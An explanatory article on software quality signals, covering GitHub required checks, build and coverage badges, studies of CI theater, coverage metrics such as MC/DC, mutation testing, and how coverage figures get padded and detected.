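Users have found the "neutral" check result confusing. In the forum thread *Does a 'Neutral' check run conclusion satisfy a required check?*, one user answered that every required check must succeed, while another had heard that "neutral" was good enough. Someone tried it on 5 May 2020, and the merge went through.

The "neutral" result is useful for advice. For example, a coverage service could report a small fall in coverage as "neutral", so the developer sees the comment but can still merge. A required check that never returns anything worse than "neutral" can delay a merge until it reports, but can't prevent one.

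GitHub is stricter about missing results than about skipped ones. It accepts a required check only on the latest commit, so even a typo fix after a green build needs a new result. If a check and a commit status share a required name, both must pass. Some projects use a merge queue, which tests approved changes again before merging them. If a required GitHub Actions check isn't set to run for the queue, no result arrives and the merge fails. TAP similarly fails a run if a test is missing, but not if it is marked SKIP. In both systems, it is easier to get past an inconvenient test by marking it as skipped than by deleting its result.

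When GitHub announced commit statuses, it noted that the service sending a status decides what counts as success. It suggested using the feature for design reviews and for confirming that contributors had signed a legal agreement. This flexibility made statuses useful to almost any project, but it also means that the same status can stand for very different requirements. For example, two projects might both require a check called "coverage" that runs LCOV with the `--fail-under-lines` option, which sets a minimum coverage percentage. If one sets the minimum at 90% and the other at 10%, a change that brings coverage down to 40% will fail the check in the first project and pass it in the second.

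## Do badges and CI tell outsiders the truth about a project?

Someone choosing between two libraries can't easily tell how well their authors test them. Reading the code and test logs could take hours, so many people settle for what's on the project's page. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, and software researchers have borrowed their theory to work out which badges are reliable.

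### Signals that are hard to fake

Signaling theory goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on hiring. An employer can't observe an applicant's ability but can see a degree, which is informative if less able people find it harder to earn. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, state the general rule that a signal is informative to the extent that it is hard to produce without the quality it is meant to indicate. Once anyone can produce it easily, it tracks quality less well, and sensible people discount it.

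An assessment signal is hard to produce without the quality it indicates. A badge from the test coverage service Coveralls is an assessment signal, because a project with no tests can't easily get a high figure. A conventional signal has meaning only by custom, so anyone can display it. The "PRs welcome" badge, which invites strangers to send pull requests, is a conventional signal, because a maintainer who ignores every pull request can still display it.

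A project can get a green build badge with little effort, because it doesn't have to run any tests. Build badges are still usually classed as assessment signals, since a CI service has to run the build.

Shen and Sood tested whether fake popularity sways developers. They picked 100 of 622 new Python packages at random and asked acquaintances to give each a GitHub "star", a public bookmark that many people read as approval. For 25 of these packages, they also bought 50 stars each. Three months later, they found no effect on downloads. In another experiment, they raised the median download count of randomly chosen packages from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect. The increases were small and the experiments could have missed a small effect, so they don't prove that fake popularity has no influence on developers.

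### What badges predicted on npm

The main study of badges, *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), examined 294,941 packages on npm, the registry from which most JavaScript developers get their libraries. It found at least one badge on 46% of them. Travis's build badge was the most common, at 31.5%.

They also ran a small survey, which 32 maintainers and 57 contributors answered. 88% of the maintainers agreed that the presence of badges indicates quality, but only 53% of the contributors did, and 61% of the contributors said that badges didn't influence their decision to contribute. Maintainers, who display the badges, apparently think more of them than contributors do.

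The researchers then checked whether packages with badges really were better, in three steps:

1. They compared packages that had a type of badge with packages that didn't.
2. They tested whether the badge improved a prediction based on things a visitor can already see, such as stars and the number of dependent packages.
3. They followed packages for nine months before and nine months after a badge first appeared, looking for a sudden jump or a change in the trend.

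The table gives the results of the last two steps. Quality-assurance badges show build status, coverage or the results of other code checks. Dependency badges show whether the libraries a package relies on are up to date.

| Quality | Packages with the badge, other things equal | When a badge first appeared | In the following months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite (quality-assurance badge) | Odds of having any tests 18 times as high; existing suites 18.3% larger | Small increase in size | Almost no change in the trend |
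| Pull requests that include tests (quality-assurance badge) | Chance 24.1% higher, and a further 16.8% with a coverage badge as well | Up 23% | Slow decline, slightly slower with a coverage badge |
| Downloads (quality-assurance badge) | About 2.2 times as many for popular packages, little difference for others | Up 33% for badges in general | Slight decline |
| Up-to-date dependencies (dependency badge) | Odds of having no outdated ones 27% higher | Score about 2.5 times better for badges in general | Decline, much slower with a dependency badge |

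The finding about tests is the most useful to an outsider. Of the packages with a quality-assurance badge, 93.5% had tests, compared with about 61% of all packages. If roughly a third of packages had such a badge, as the adoption figures suggest, only about 44% of those without one had tests.

But the badge was much better at predicting whether a package had any tests than how large its test suite was. Adding badges to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 4.4% to 22.6% for having any tests, but only from 78.2% to 78.4% for suite size. The researchers measured size in bytes, which doesn't show whether the tests can catch a bug.

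The improvement in dependencies faded faster in packages without a dependency badge. The researchers scored each dependency by how far it lagged behind the newest release, with 20 points for a major version, 5 for a minor one and 1 for a patch. The model's rounded coefficients imply that, after the initial improvement, the score worsened by about 15% a month in packages without the badge and 4% in those with it. At those rates, the gain would disappear in about seven months without the badge and in nearly two years with it.

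That difference fits signaling theory, but other results fit less well. Packages with badges that only gave information, such as the version or the licence, had 17% higher odds of having no outdated dependencies. Trockman and colleagues suspect that maintainers often add badges during a general clean-up, which could also explain some of the sudden jumps in the table. Reported issues took about 30% longer to close in packages with support badges, such as a link to a chat room. Among popular packages, those with more than about five badges tended to have fewer downloads.

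The researchers point out that they usually couldn't separate the effect of a badge from the effect of the practice behind it. For example, a package that displays a Travis badge also uses Travis. This limitation matters to a maintainer who hopes that adding a badge will improve the project, but less to a visitor, who only needs the badge to correlate with quality.

The analysis also ignored the value on the badge, a stated limit that matters more to visitors than the other one. "Build failing" counted the same as "build passing", and 12% coverage the same as 95%. The study therefore shows that having a build badge is informative, but not that a green badge is better than a red one.

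A later study of more languages adds little evidence. In *What Can We Learn from Quality Assurance Badges in Open-Source Software?*, Li, Lou and colleagues collected 100,000 popular GitHub projects in August 2021 and found quality-assurance badges on 29.3% of them. After controls for size, age and activity, projects with these badges had significantly fewer bug reports and more test code. But with so many projects, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Taken at face value, the published coefficients amount to 0.04 fewer bug reports and 0.007 more lines of test code per project.

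### Continuous integration theater

A team can install a CI service without changing how the team works. The consultancy Thoughtworks warned against this, calling it "CI theatre". In one of the developer interviews described in a post on the website of the CI server GoCD, "David" said that his company practised CI because it used CircleCI. But he had worked on a separate branch until he had changed 100 files and 7,000 lines, and was then overwhelmed by having to explain the changes to his colleagues. According to the post, 90% of those interviewed said they practised CI, whether or not they followed its basic principles.

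*Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) looked for four symptoms in 1,270 Java and Ruby projects that used Travis CI: infrequent commits, poor coverage, builds that stay broken and builds that take too long. *Continuous Integration Theater in GitHub Actions* (Rorseth) repeated the analysis on 1,156 projects in a wider range of languages.

| Symptom | Travis CI | GitHub Actions |
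|---|---|---|
| Infrequent commits to the mainline | 60% of projects were below the average of 2.36 a day | 78% were below the average of 1.18 a day |
| Poor coverage | Mean of 79%, from 51 projects | Mean of 68%, from 23 projects |
| Long breakages | 85% had at least one of more than 4 days | 52% had at least one of more than 23 hours |
| Slow builds | 16% of 261 projects had at least one of more than 10 minutes | 81% had at least one of more than 10 minutes |

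Several of these figures depend on the thresholds the studies used. Both studies classed a project's commits as infrequent if it fell below the sample's average. When a few very busy projects pull up the average, most of the others will be below it however well they work. A project that merged exactly once a day would meet Fowler's standard for CI and still count as infrequent in both studies. A small, finished library may also have few commits because there is little left to do.

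The threshold for long breakages has a similar problem. Both studies set it so that a quarter of all breakages exceeded it, then counted the projects with at least one long breakage. If long breakages were spread at random among all breakages, a project with seven breakages would have about an 87% chance of at least one long one, even if its developers were no more careless than others. Felidré and colleagues acknowledge that taking thresholds from the sample could make some conclusions self-evident, but they found no accepted standard to use instead.

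Rorseth's conclusion that developers were committing less often than in the Travis study may depend on how the average was calculated. Rorseth's average of 1.18 commits per day includes days with no commits. Without those days it would be 3.15, which is higher than the Travis figure, and Felidré and colleagues don't specify whether they included such days. The coverage figures come only from projects that used Coveralls, so they may be better than those of projects that never measured coverage.

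The studies give stronger evidence of how much projects differ. In the Travis sample, coverage ranged from 4% to 100%. Large projects repaired a broken build in one or two days on average, and very small ones took about 20. In the GitHub Actions sample, half the breakages ended within an hour and a half, but the longest lasted more than 491 days.

### What a visitor can infer from a red badge

Trockman and colleagues ignored the badge's value, a gap that newer data can partly fill. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.9 million GitHub Actions runs from February to September 2026. It measured "failing streaks", which last from a workflow's first failure until it next succeeds. The median streak lasted only 1.9 hours.

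However, a visitor is more likely to arrive during a long failing streak than a short one. The 19.5% of streaks that lasted more than a day made up 91.7% of all failing time. So someone who checks a workflow at a random moment and finds it failing has about a nine in ten chance of seeing one of these longer streaks.

Even a long failure may have little to do with the code. About a third of failure streaks began without any change to the repository, and 42% ended without one. In a sample of 100 streaks, those that ended without a change were most often caused by a network problem or an outside service. Developers may also still be active during a long failure. Of the streaks in which a scheduled workflow failed for more than a week, 74% included new commits. GitHub notifies only the person who last changed the workflow's schedule, and only if that person has asked for notifications, so the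 other developers may not know that it is failing.

### Good evidence on average, weak evidence about one project

The npm study and the theater studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Trockman and colleagues compared packages with badges to packages without them. Felidré and colleagues, like Rorseth, judged projects with CI against a standard of good practice. Projects with badges can be better than those without and still fall short of that standard.

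Suppose a developer has to choose between two unfamiliar npm packages, and only one has a build badge. On the 2017 figures, the one with the badge has about a 94% chance of having tests and the other about 44%, so the badge is a good reason to look at that package first. If both have the badge, it can't help her choose, even though one may have a single trivial test and the other thousands.

The badge predicts tests well even though it is easy to earn without them, probably because few maintainers had a reason to fake it. The author of a small free library gains little from impressing strangers, and maintainers usually set up Travis to run tests they already have. In that case, the badge could become less reliable if companies began to require it of every library they use, as Goodhart's law predicts.

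A green result can also mislead people unintentionally, as Jeon's release gate did. *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) describes a project with 13 workflow files, only two of which had any record of running. At another project, a reviewer offered to remove the coverage run, saying "I have not looked at the results in years".

The number on a coverage badge can also be misleading. ConnectBot, an Android app, had the 4% coverage in the Travis sample, which later rose to 29% in a single commit. Felidré and colleagues inspected the commit and found that its author had excluded some directories from the build. They mention no new tests.

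Trockman's team advises visitors to favour badges backed by an analysis and to treat them as starting points for a closer look (CMU STRUDEL, *Badges on npm packages*). Other researchers want signals that depend on what maintainers have done over time. *Beyond Stars* (2026) presents a tool that measures how quickly a package's developers update its dependencies and adopt security fixes. A maintainer could still game such a measure, but only by continuing to update the package.

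AI coding assistants now install many packages themselves but rarely look at the signals a project provides, so those signals do little to help them. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested four kinds of evidence, including signed releases and attestations of how a package was built. The assistants retrieved the attestation in 2.1% of 192 trials, the highest rate of the four. When the researchers supplied all four together, the rate was 0.5%.

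## What does a coverage percentage measure, and does it predict how many bugs tests catch?

A coverage percentage depends on which parts of the program the tool counts, and the same tests can score 100% by one measure and 0% by another.

### Three ways to count

A decision is a true-or-false expression, such as the one in an `if` statement, that determines what the program does next. The individual true-or-false parts that "and", "or" and "not" join together are its conditions. Three common measures are:

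- Statement coverage = statements that ran ÷ all executable statements
- Decision coverage = decision outcomes that occurred ÷ all possible decision outcomes
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) = conditions shown to affect the outcome independently ÷ all conditions

To show that a condition independently affects a decision, a developer needs two tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes for the decision.

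Suppose the sales-tax function now has exemptions. Some buyers pay no tax, and nobody pays tax on packaged food:

```
def total(price, rate, exempt, food, packaged):
    if exempt or (food and packaged):
        rate = 0
    return round(price * (1 + rate), 2)
```

The function's body has three executable statements, one decision and three conditions. The developer adds four tests one at a time, all with a price of $9.99 and a rate of 8%. The last three columns show the coverage so far:

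| Test | `exempt` | `food` | `packaged` | Expected total | Statement | Decision | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | $9.99 | 3/3 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 2 | false | false | true | $10.79 | 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 3 | false | true | true | $9.99 | 100% | 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | false | true | false | $10.79 | 100% | 100% | 3/3 = 100% |

Test 1 runs every statement. Test 2 differs from test 1 only in `exempt` and makes the decision false, so the pair shows that changing `exempt` alone can change the decision. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for `food`, and tests 3 and 4 for `packaged`.

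The first two tests achieve full statement and decision coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the food rule and written only `if exempt:`. Test 3 would catch that mistake.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. In a NASA tutorial, Hayhurst (2001) cites a sample of aircraft software in which two decisions had 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests. However, about 81% of the expressions in that sample had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage.

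Some tools calculate the MC/DC percentage differently. Verifysoft's *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* describes a tool that counts decision outcomes as well as conditions. If each outcome and each condition counts as one point, tests 1 and 2 earn three points out of five, or 60% instead of 33%.

### What the percentage leaves out

If the developer deleted the assertions from all four tests, the tests would still run the same code and all three measures would stay at 100%, but the tests could catch little except a crash.

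Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If a negative price should produce an error but the programmer forgot the check, the coverage tool has no unexecuted statement to report and can still show 100%. Even when the code is there, the tests may run it without trying the values that make it fail. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender write on Google's testing blog that coverage analysis easily finds a path the tests missed, but can rarely, if ever, find a missed edge case in code the tests did run.

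A low coverage figure is more informative than a high one. If the tests run only 30% of the statements, they can't catch a bug that appears only when one of the other 70% runs.

### How the number gained authority

IBM was measuring coverage by the late 1960s. Hayhurst says it remained appealing partly because nobody had found an objective measure of software quality and because testing every possible input is impractical.

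DO-178B, a standard that developers use to get aircraft software approved, requires stricter test coverage for software whose failure would do more harm. Level C software needs statement coverage, and level B needs decision coverage as well. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, also needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

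The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now recognizes a successor standard, DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178C an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, so developers can seek approval in another way. A developer who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

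The aviation process also makes up for much of what coverage misses. Developers write tests from the software's requirements and check that every requirement has a test before they measure coverage. If the requirements said that a negative price must give an error, a test would expose the missing check. Code counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement, so a test without an assertion isn't enough. Developers also investigate why any code didn't run, and may find an undocumented requirement or a function nobody asked for. An ordinary software team that adopts only the percentage gets none of these safeguards.

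Hosted services such as Codecov and Coveralls brought coverage figures to ordinary projects, as badges and as checks on proposed changes. Developers sometimes ignore these checks. Sterk, Wessel and Hooten (2024) surveyed developers about why they ignore Codecov's.

### Google's guidelines

Google has used coverage since at least 2006. Ivanković (2014) described a dashboard where teams could compare their coverage with that of any other project or Google as a whole. Google also shows coverage during code review, when a colleague examines a change before it is added to the shared code.

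*Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) describes a coverage system that a team turns on with one setting. When a developer sends a change for review, the system measures coverage only if it finds no failing tests. The review page then colours a line's number green if the tests ran that line and orange if they didn't. It also gives two coverage percentages for each file, one for the whole file and one for only the lines the developer added or modified.

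Measuring coverage of new lines separately can reveal untested code that is easy to miss in the overall percentage. Suppose the tests run 81 of a file's 90 lines, or 90%, and a developer adds ten untested lines. The file's coverage falls only to 81%, but coverage of the new lines is 0%.

In February 2019 Google asked 3,000 randomly chosen contributors how often they found coverage useful, and 512 replied. Of those, 45% found it useful often or very often when writing a change, and 40% when reviewing one. Of the 286 who added a comment, 60% were positive about coverage and 16% negative. People who use coverage may have been more likely to answer, so these figures could be too high. On a typical day only 0.5% of developers ran the coverage command themselves, while 33.5% ran tests by hand, which suggests that most use coverage because the review page shows it to them.

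Google's guidelines call 60% coverage "acceptable", 75% "commendable" and 90% "exemplary". Google sets no company-wide minimum, but many projects adopt these levels as goals, with separate minimums of 70%, 80% and 90% for individual changes. Arguelles and colleagues argue that the product's owners should decide how much testing is enough, because that depends on how critical the code is, how often it changes and how long it will last. They want teams to block code that misses the team's own standard, but warn that engineers may treat the target as a box to tick.

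Ivanković and colleagues could not say whether coverage had improved Google's software, because they knew of no single reliable measure of code quality.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether tests notice mistakes. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, it survives. Here are four possible mutants of the tax function:

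| Change | Tests 1 and 2 | All four tests | All four without assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `food and packaged` becomes `food or packaged` | Killed | Killed | Survives |
| `food and packaged` becomes `food` | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| `food and packaged` becomes `False` | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| `rate = 0` becomes `rate = 1` | Killed | Killed | Survives |
| Share killed | 50% | 100% | 0% |

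All three sets of tests have 100% statement and decision coverage, but they kill very different shares of the mutants. Mutation testing therefore detects missing assertions. It can't detect the missing check for negative prices, because it can only alter existing code.

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. Suppose a loop counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when `index == 10`. If the tool changes `==` to `>=`, the loop still stops at ten, so no test can tell the difference. This is an equivalent mutant, and the mutation score should leave it out:

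Mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so a person has to inspect the surviving mutants. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing, because the tool reruns tests for each mutant, and a large program can have tens of thousands of them.

### Comparing test suites of the same size

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to check whether coverage predicts how many faults a test suite catches. They built 31,000 suites by randomly sampling the existing tests of five Java systems, which ranged from roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each system, they made 1,000 suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the system had enough.

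Each suite received two scores. The raw score was the share of all non-equivalent mutants that the suite killed. The normalized score counted only mutants in code that the suite ran, so it measured how thoroughly the suite tested that code. Suppose suite A runs 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% of the code and kills 70% of the mutants there. If the mutants are spread evenly, B has the higher raw score (42% against 40%), but A has the higher normalized score (80% against 70%).

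To relate these scores to coverage, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which compares suites in pairs. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs in which the suite with more coverage also has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower one. A τ of 0.8 means that coverage ranks 90% of pairs correctly. The last two columns show τ for statement coverage when the comparison ignores suite size:

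| System | Statement coverage of the full suite | Mutants assumed equivalent | τ with raw score | τ with normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 67% | 35% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 76% | 11% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 27% | 0.4% | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 91% | 11% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These correlations are mostly high, but a suite of 300 tests usually runs more code and kills more mutants than a suite of three. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. It was generally moderate for the raw score and low for the normalized one. For Joda Time it dropped to almost zero, while for Apache POI's raw score it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85.

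The study is most relevant to someone choosing between two test suites of equal size for the same program. In that case, higher coverage is some evidence that a suite will catch more faults, but it reveals little about how well the suite tests the code it runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should use coverage to find poorly tested code, but not as a target.

Even a modest correlation can be useful, though. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that when τ is 0.30, the test suite with higher coverage in a pair is about twice as likely to be better at detecting faults as it is to be worse.

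The scores also depend on how the researchers identified equivalent mutants. Inspecting thousands of survivors by hand was impractical, so they assumed that any mutant the full test suite missed was equivalent. The full suite therefore scores 100%, even if it has many real gaps. In effect, the raw score is the percentage of mutants killed by the full suite that a smaller suite also kills.

HSQLDB's full test suite ran only 27% of the program's statements but killed 99.6% of the mutants, which would be impossible if the mutants were spread evenly over the program's code. Because these figures are so puzzling, I give HSQLDB's negative correlation little weight.

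Inozemtseva and Holmes also found that decision coverage and a stricter measure, modified condition coverage, ranked the suites almost exactly as statement coverage did. They suggested that aviation's MC/DC rule may add cost without adding quality. But modified condition coverage differs from MC/DC because it requires every combination of conditions. The suites were also random subsets that nobody had designed to meet such a standard, and even the best full suite reached only 70% modified condition coverage. The result is therefore weak evidence about aircraft software that developers test against its requirements.

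### Comparing different projects

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) presented a more favourable result at the same conference, in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They argued that developers seldom choose between rival test suites and usually want to know whether the one they have needs more tests. They therefore compared different projects, using the tests each project's developers had written.

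They began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of these wouldn't build, had failing tests or took too long to analyse, which left 232 for the comparison of statement coverage with mutation score. The best-fitting line was:

Mutation score = 0.87 × statement coverage

A project with 80% coverage would have a predicted mutation score of about 70%. Statement coverage predicted the score slightly better than branch coverage did. The fitted line explained 94% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.94), compared with 72% for automatically generated tests (R² = 0.72).

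The R² of 0.94 probably overstates how well coverage predicts the result. The researchers forced the line through zero, because tests that run no code can't kill a mutant. For such a line, statistical software usually measures variation from zero instead of from the average, which tends to raise R². Kendall's τ, which avoids this problem, was still high at 0.82. But among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, R² was 0.95 while τ was only 0.46, which means that ranking projects by coverage put only about 73% of pairs in the right order.

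Coverage therefore distinguishes poorly tested projects from well-tested ones, but it is much less useful for ranking the well-tested ones. The study also doesn't report which projects enforced a minimum coverage level. Under Goodhart's law, the relationship would probably be weaker in those that did, since developers can raise the figure with tests that check little.

The two 2014 studies are compatible. Gopinath and colleagues compared projects whose coverage ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of equal size for the same program, where coverage varies less.

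Both studies used mutants in place of real bugs. Groce and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the more favourable study, thought this might exaggerate the value of coverage. Mutation tools spread their changes throughout a program, usually with at least one mutant per statement, so a suite that runs half the statements can't kill many more than half the mutants. Real bugs may cluster in a few difficult places, in which case overall coverage would be a weaker predictor of how many the tests catch.

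### Was it right to control for size?

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), a team that included researchers from both 2014 studies, tried to resolve the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They concluded that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading.

Developers don't set out to write exactly 300 tests, and they don't choose tests at random. The number of tests is also a poor measure of size, since one test may check a single function and another the whole program. Controlling for size may also remove part of the benefit of coverage. If a developer writes a test for an untested line to raise coverage, the suite grows by one test, and comparing only suites of equal size leaves out any bugs that extra test catches.

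Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in studies that record only whether a suite caught a particular bug. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect the bug, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests would catch it about 91% of the time. Because so few suites miss the bug, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection can't exceed about 0.56, even if the underlying relationship is perfect. This limit doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed instead of a yes-or-no result, but the other objections do.

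In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of past faults in Java programs. For each bug, they drew at random from the developers' existing tests, keeping only those that covered something new, until no test could add coverage. They repeated this process 100 times and compared the results with the same number of tests chosen purely at random, and with tests chosen because they killed new mutants.

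On average, tests chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the bug than random tests. They also did at least as well as the same number of tests chosen to kill mutants, until there was no more coverage to gain. After that, choosing tests to kill the remaining mutants worked best. Suites reduced to the tests needed for full coverage lost much of their ability to detect bugs, but most suites reduced by mutation score kept it.

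These findings are most useful to a developer deciding which test to add next. It makes sense to start with code that no test runs, then look for mutants that the tests don't kill. But the experiment selected from existing tests, so it can't show how good a test someone would write when asked to cover a particular line.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, described the link between coverage and test quality as a matter of continuing debate. Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *Productive Coverage*, questioned the usual practice of treating every uncovered statement as equally important. They tried directing Google's developers to the uncovered code that most needed tests, and reported better tests and fewer defects.

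## How is coverage raised without better testing, and what detects it?

A coverage check tests whether at least a minimum percentage of the counted lines are run. A developer who falls short can test more of the program's behaviour, but coverage padding may be quicker. This means running more lines, counting fewer or lowering the minimum without making the tests better at finding faults.

### Four ways to pass the check

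Suppose the tests run 700 of a project's 1,000 lines and the project requires 80%.

| What the developer does | Lines run | Lines counted | Coverage | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 1,000 | 70% | 80% |
| Calls 100 untested lines and asserts nothing | 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Tests 100 lines of trivial code | 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Excludes 125 untested lines | 700 | 875 | 80% | 80% |
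| Lowers the minimum | 700 | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |

Tests of trivial code, such as a function that only returns a stored name, are the hardest to call padding because their assertions may be good. Fowler's *Test Coverage* (2012) objects that these tests look for things that rarely go wrong and distract developers from what matters.

LCOV lets developers exclude whole files and directories as well as marked lines, according to *Differential coverage* (2020). Exclusions can also be legitimate. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) lists good reasons for leaving code untested, such as states that would be unsafe to provoke on a real machine and features that the product doesn't use. It asks developers to document a reason for every exclusion. Without a documented reason, a reviewer can't tell whether code was left untested because testing it was unsafe or just inconvenient.

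### A test that cannot fail

One programmer argued against coverage targets in 2015 with a rule that makes a customer "gold" when purchases reach 10,000. In Python it could look like this:

```
def is_gold(total_purchases):
    return total_purchases >= 10000
```

The function has one statement, so any test that calls it gives 100% coverage. The table shows which of four mutants (deliberate small faults) each set of tests would kill:

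| Change to the function | One call, no assertion | Asserts that 0 is not gold | Also asserts that 20,000 is gold | Asserts the right answer for 100, 9,999, 10,000 and 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns false | Survives | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Always returns true | Survives | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `10000` becomes `9999` | Survives | Survives | Survives | Killed |

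A test without assertions can't detect a mutant that changes only the answer. The test in the original example also ignored every error, so even a crash wouldn't have made it fail. Only a test at exactly 10,000 can distinguish "at least" from "more than", and adding it doesn't change the coverage.

A target can also discourage better code. If a developer makes the function raise an error when the amount is missing, the function will have three statements, but the existing tests will run only two. Coverage will fall to 67% until somebody tests the error, so a developer in a hurry may leave the check out.

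In 2025 the same programmer withdrew the claim that anyone can easily reach 100% by cheating. He tried the trick on a method that looks up a restaurant reservation in a database. He gave it a made-up database address, so it failed when it tried to connect, and coverage reached only 18%. Covering the rest would take a working database with the right tables and a known reservation in it. A developer who sets that up has done most of the work of writing a real test, and adding assertions takes little extra effort.

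### How common is padding?

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. *Flaws in coverage measurement* quotes the advice in Brian Marick's *How to Misuse Code Coverage* (1999) that coverage tools should "enhance thought, not replace it". Fowler quotes Marick's distinction between expecting high coverage, as Marick did, and requiring it, as managers sometimes do. In *Test Coverage*, Van Deursen (2013) warned that managers who use the coverage figure to run a project give developers a reason to write useless tests, which create false confidence and, in his view, undermine the team's testing culture. He gave no count of how often this happens.

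Stories of gamed coverage are often indirect. Fowler's well-known account of a team that wrote tests without assertions came from a friend of a friend. Shore's *Don't Measure Unit Test Code Coverage* describes managers who made developers add a comment to every commit. The most common comment was "a", which became "a a a" when the managers required several words. This illustrates Goodhart's law well, but it isn't about coverage.

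A 2023 study by Hossain and colleagues, cited in *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026), found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code that mature test suites executed and the share whose results they checked. In the extreme case, a tool can remove a method's logic without making any test fail. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods "pseudo-tested".

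These measurements don't show anyone's motive. A developer may leave out an assertion through haste or because the right answer is hard to work out. There is even less evidence about exclusions. The Android app that Felidré and colleagues inspected is one documented case, but no study seems to have counted how often developers do this. The amount of deliberate padding is therefore unknown.

### Stricter rules for the percentage

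Many teams apply the coverage minimum only to the lines that a change adds or modifies. Codecov calls the coverage of these lines patch coverage, and Google calls it delta coverage. This approach exposes untested new code that the overall figure would hide, and developers don't have to write tests for old code that others left untested. But the figure is erratic for small changes, since one untested line out of two gives 50%. It also ignores the rest of the program, so a developer could delete another file's tests and still score 100%.

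A rule that total coverage must not fall would catch that deletion, but it would also block some harmless changes. Suppose the tests run 900 of 1,000 lines, and a developer removes 200 well-tested lines that duplicate others. The tests now run 700 of 800 lines, and coverage drops from 90% to 87.5%, although every remaining line is as well tested as before. A team can avoid this by allowing small falls, but many small falls add up to a large one.

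Sterk (2023), in *Exploring Code Coverage in Open-Source Development*, asked 278 developers why they ignore failing coverage checks. Some said the code was complicated to test, the change was trivial, or the change was too important to wait. Contributors were about twice as likely as maintainers to consider fixing coverage a waste of time, while maintainers worried more about scaring newcomers away.

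Neither rule can detect a missing assertion.

### Mutants in code review

Google looks for missing assertions by showing developers surviving mutants during code review. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which mutates only changed lines that the tests already run and makes at most one mutant per line. It then runs the relevant tests on each mutant and displays some of the survivors beside the code, up to seven per file. For the gold rule, the note might show that every test still passes when `>=` becomes `>`. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and developers can mark a mutant "Not useful".

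At first, Google's developers considered 85% of the mutants unproductive, meaning that no test could detect them or that such a test wouldn't be worth having. For example, a mutant might change the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this, but it would also fail whenever somebody made a harmless change to the capacity. Over six years, Google turned developers' feedback into rules about which code not to mutate, and the productive share rose from 15% to 89%. A team that installs a mutation tool without such rules may start with a similarly high share of unproductive mutants. It also has to run more tests, and a developer needs several minutes to deal with each mutant.

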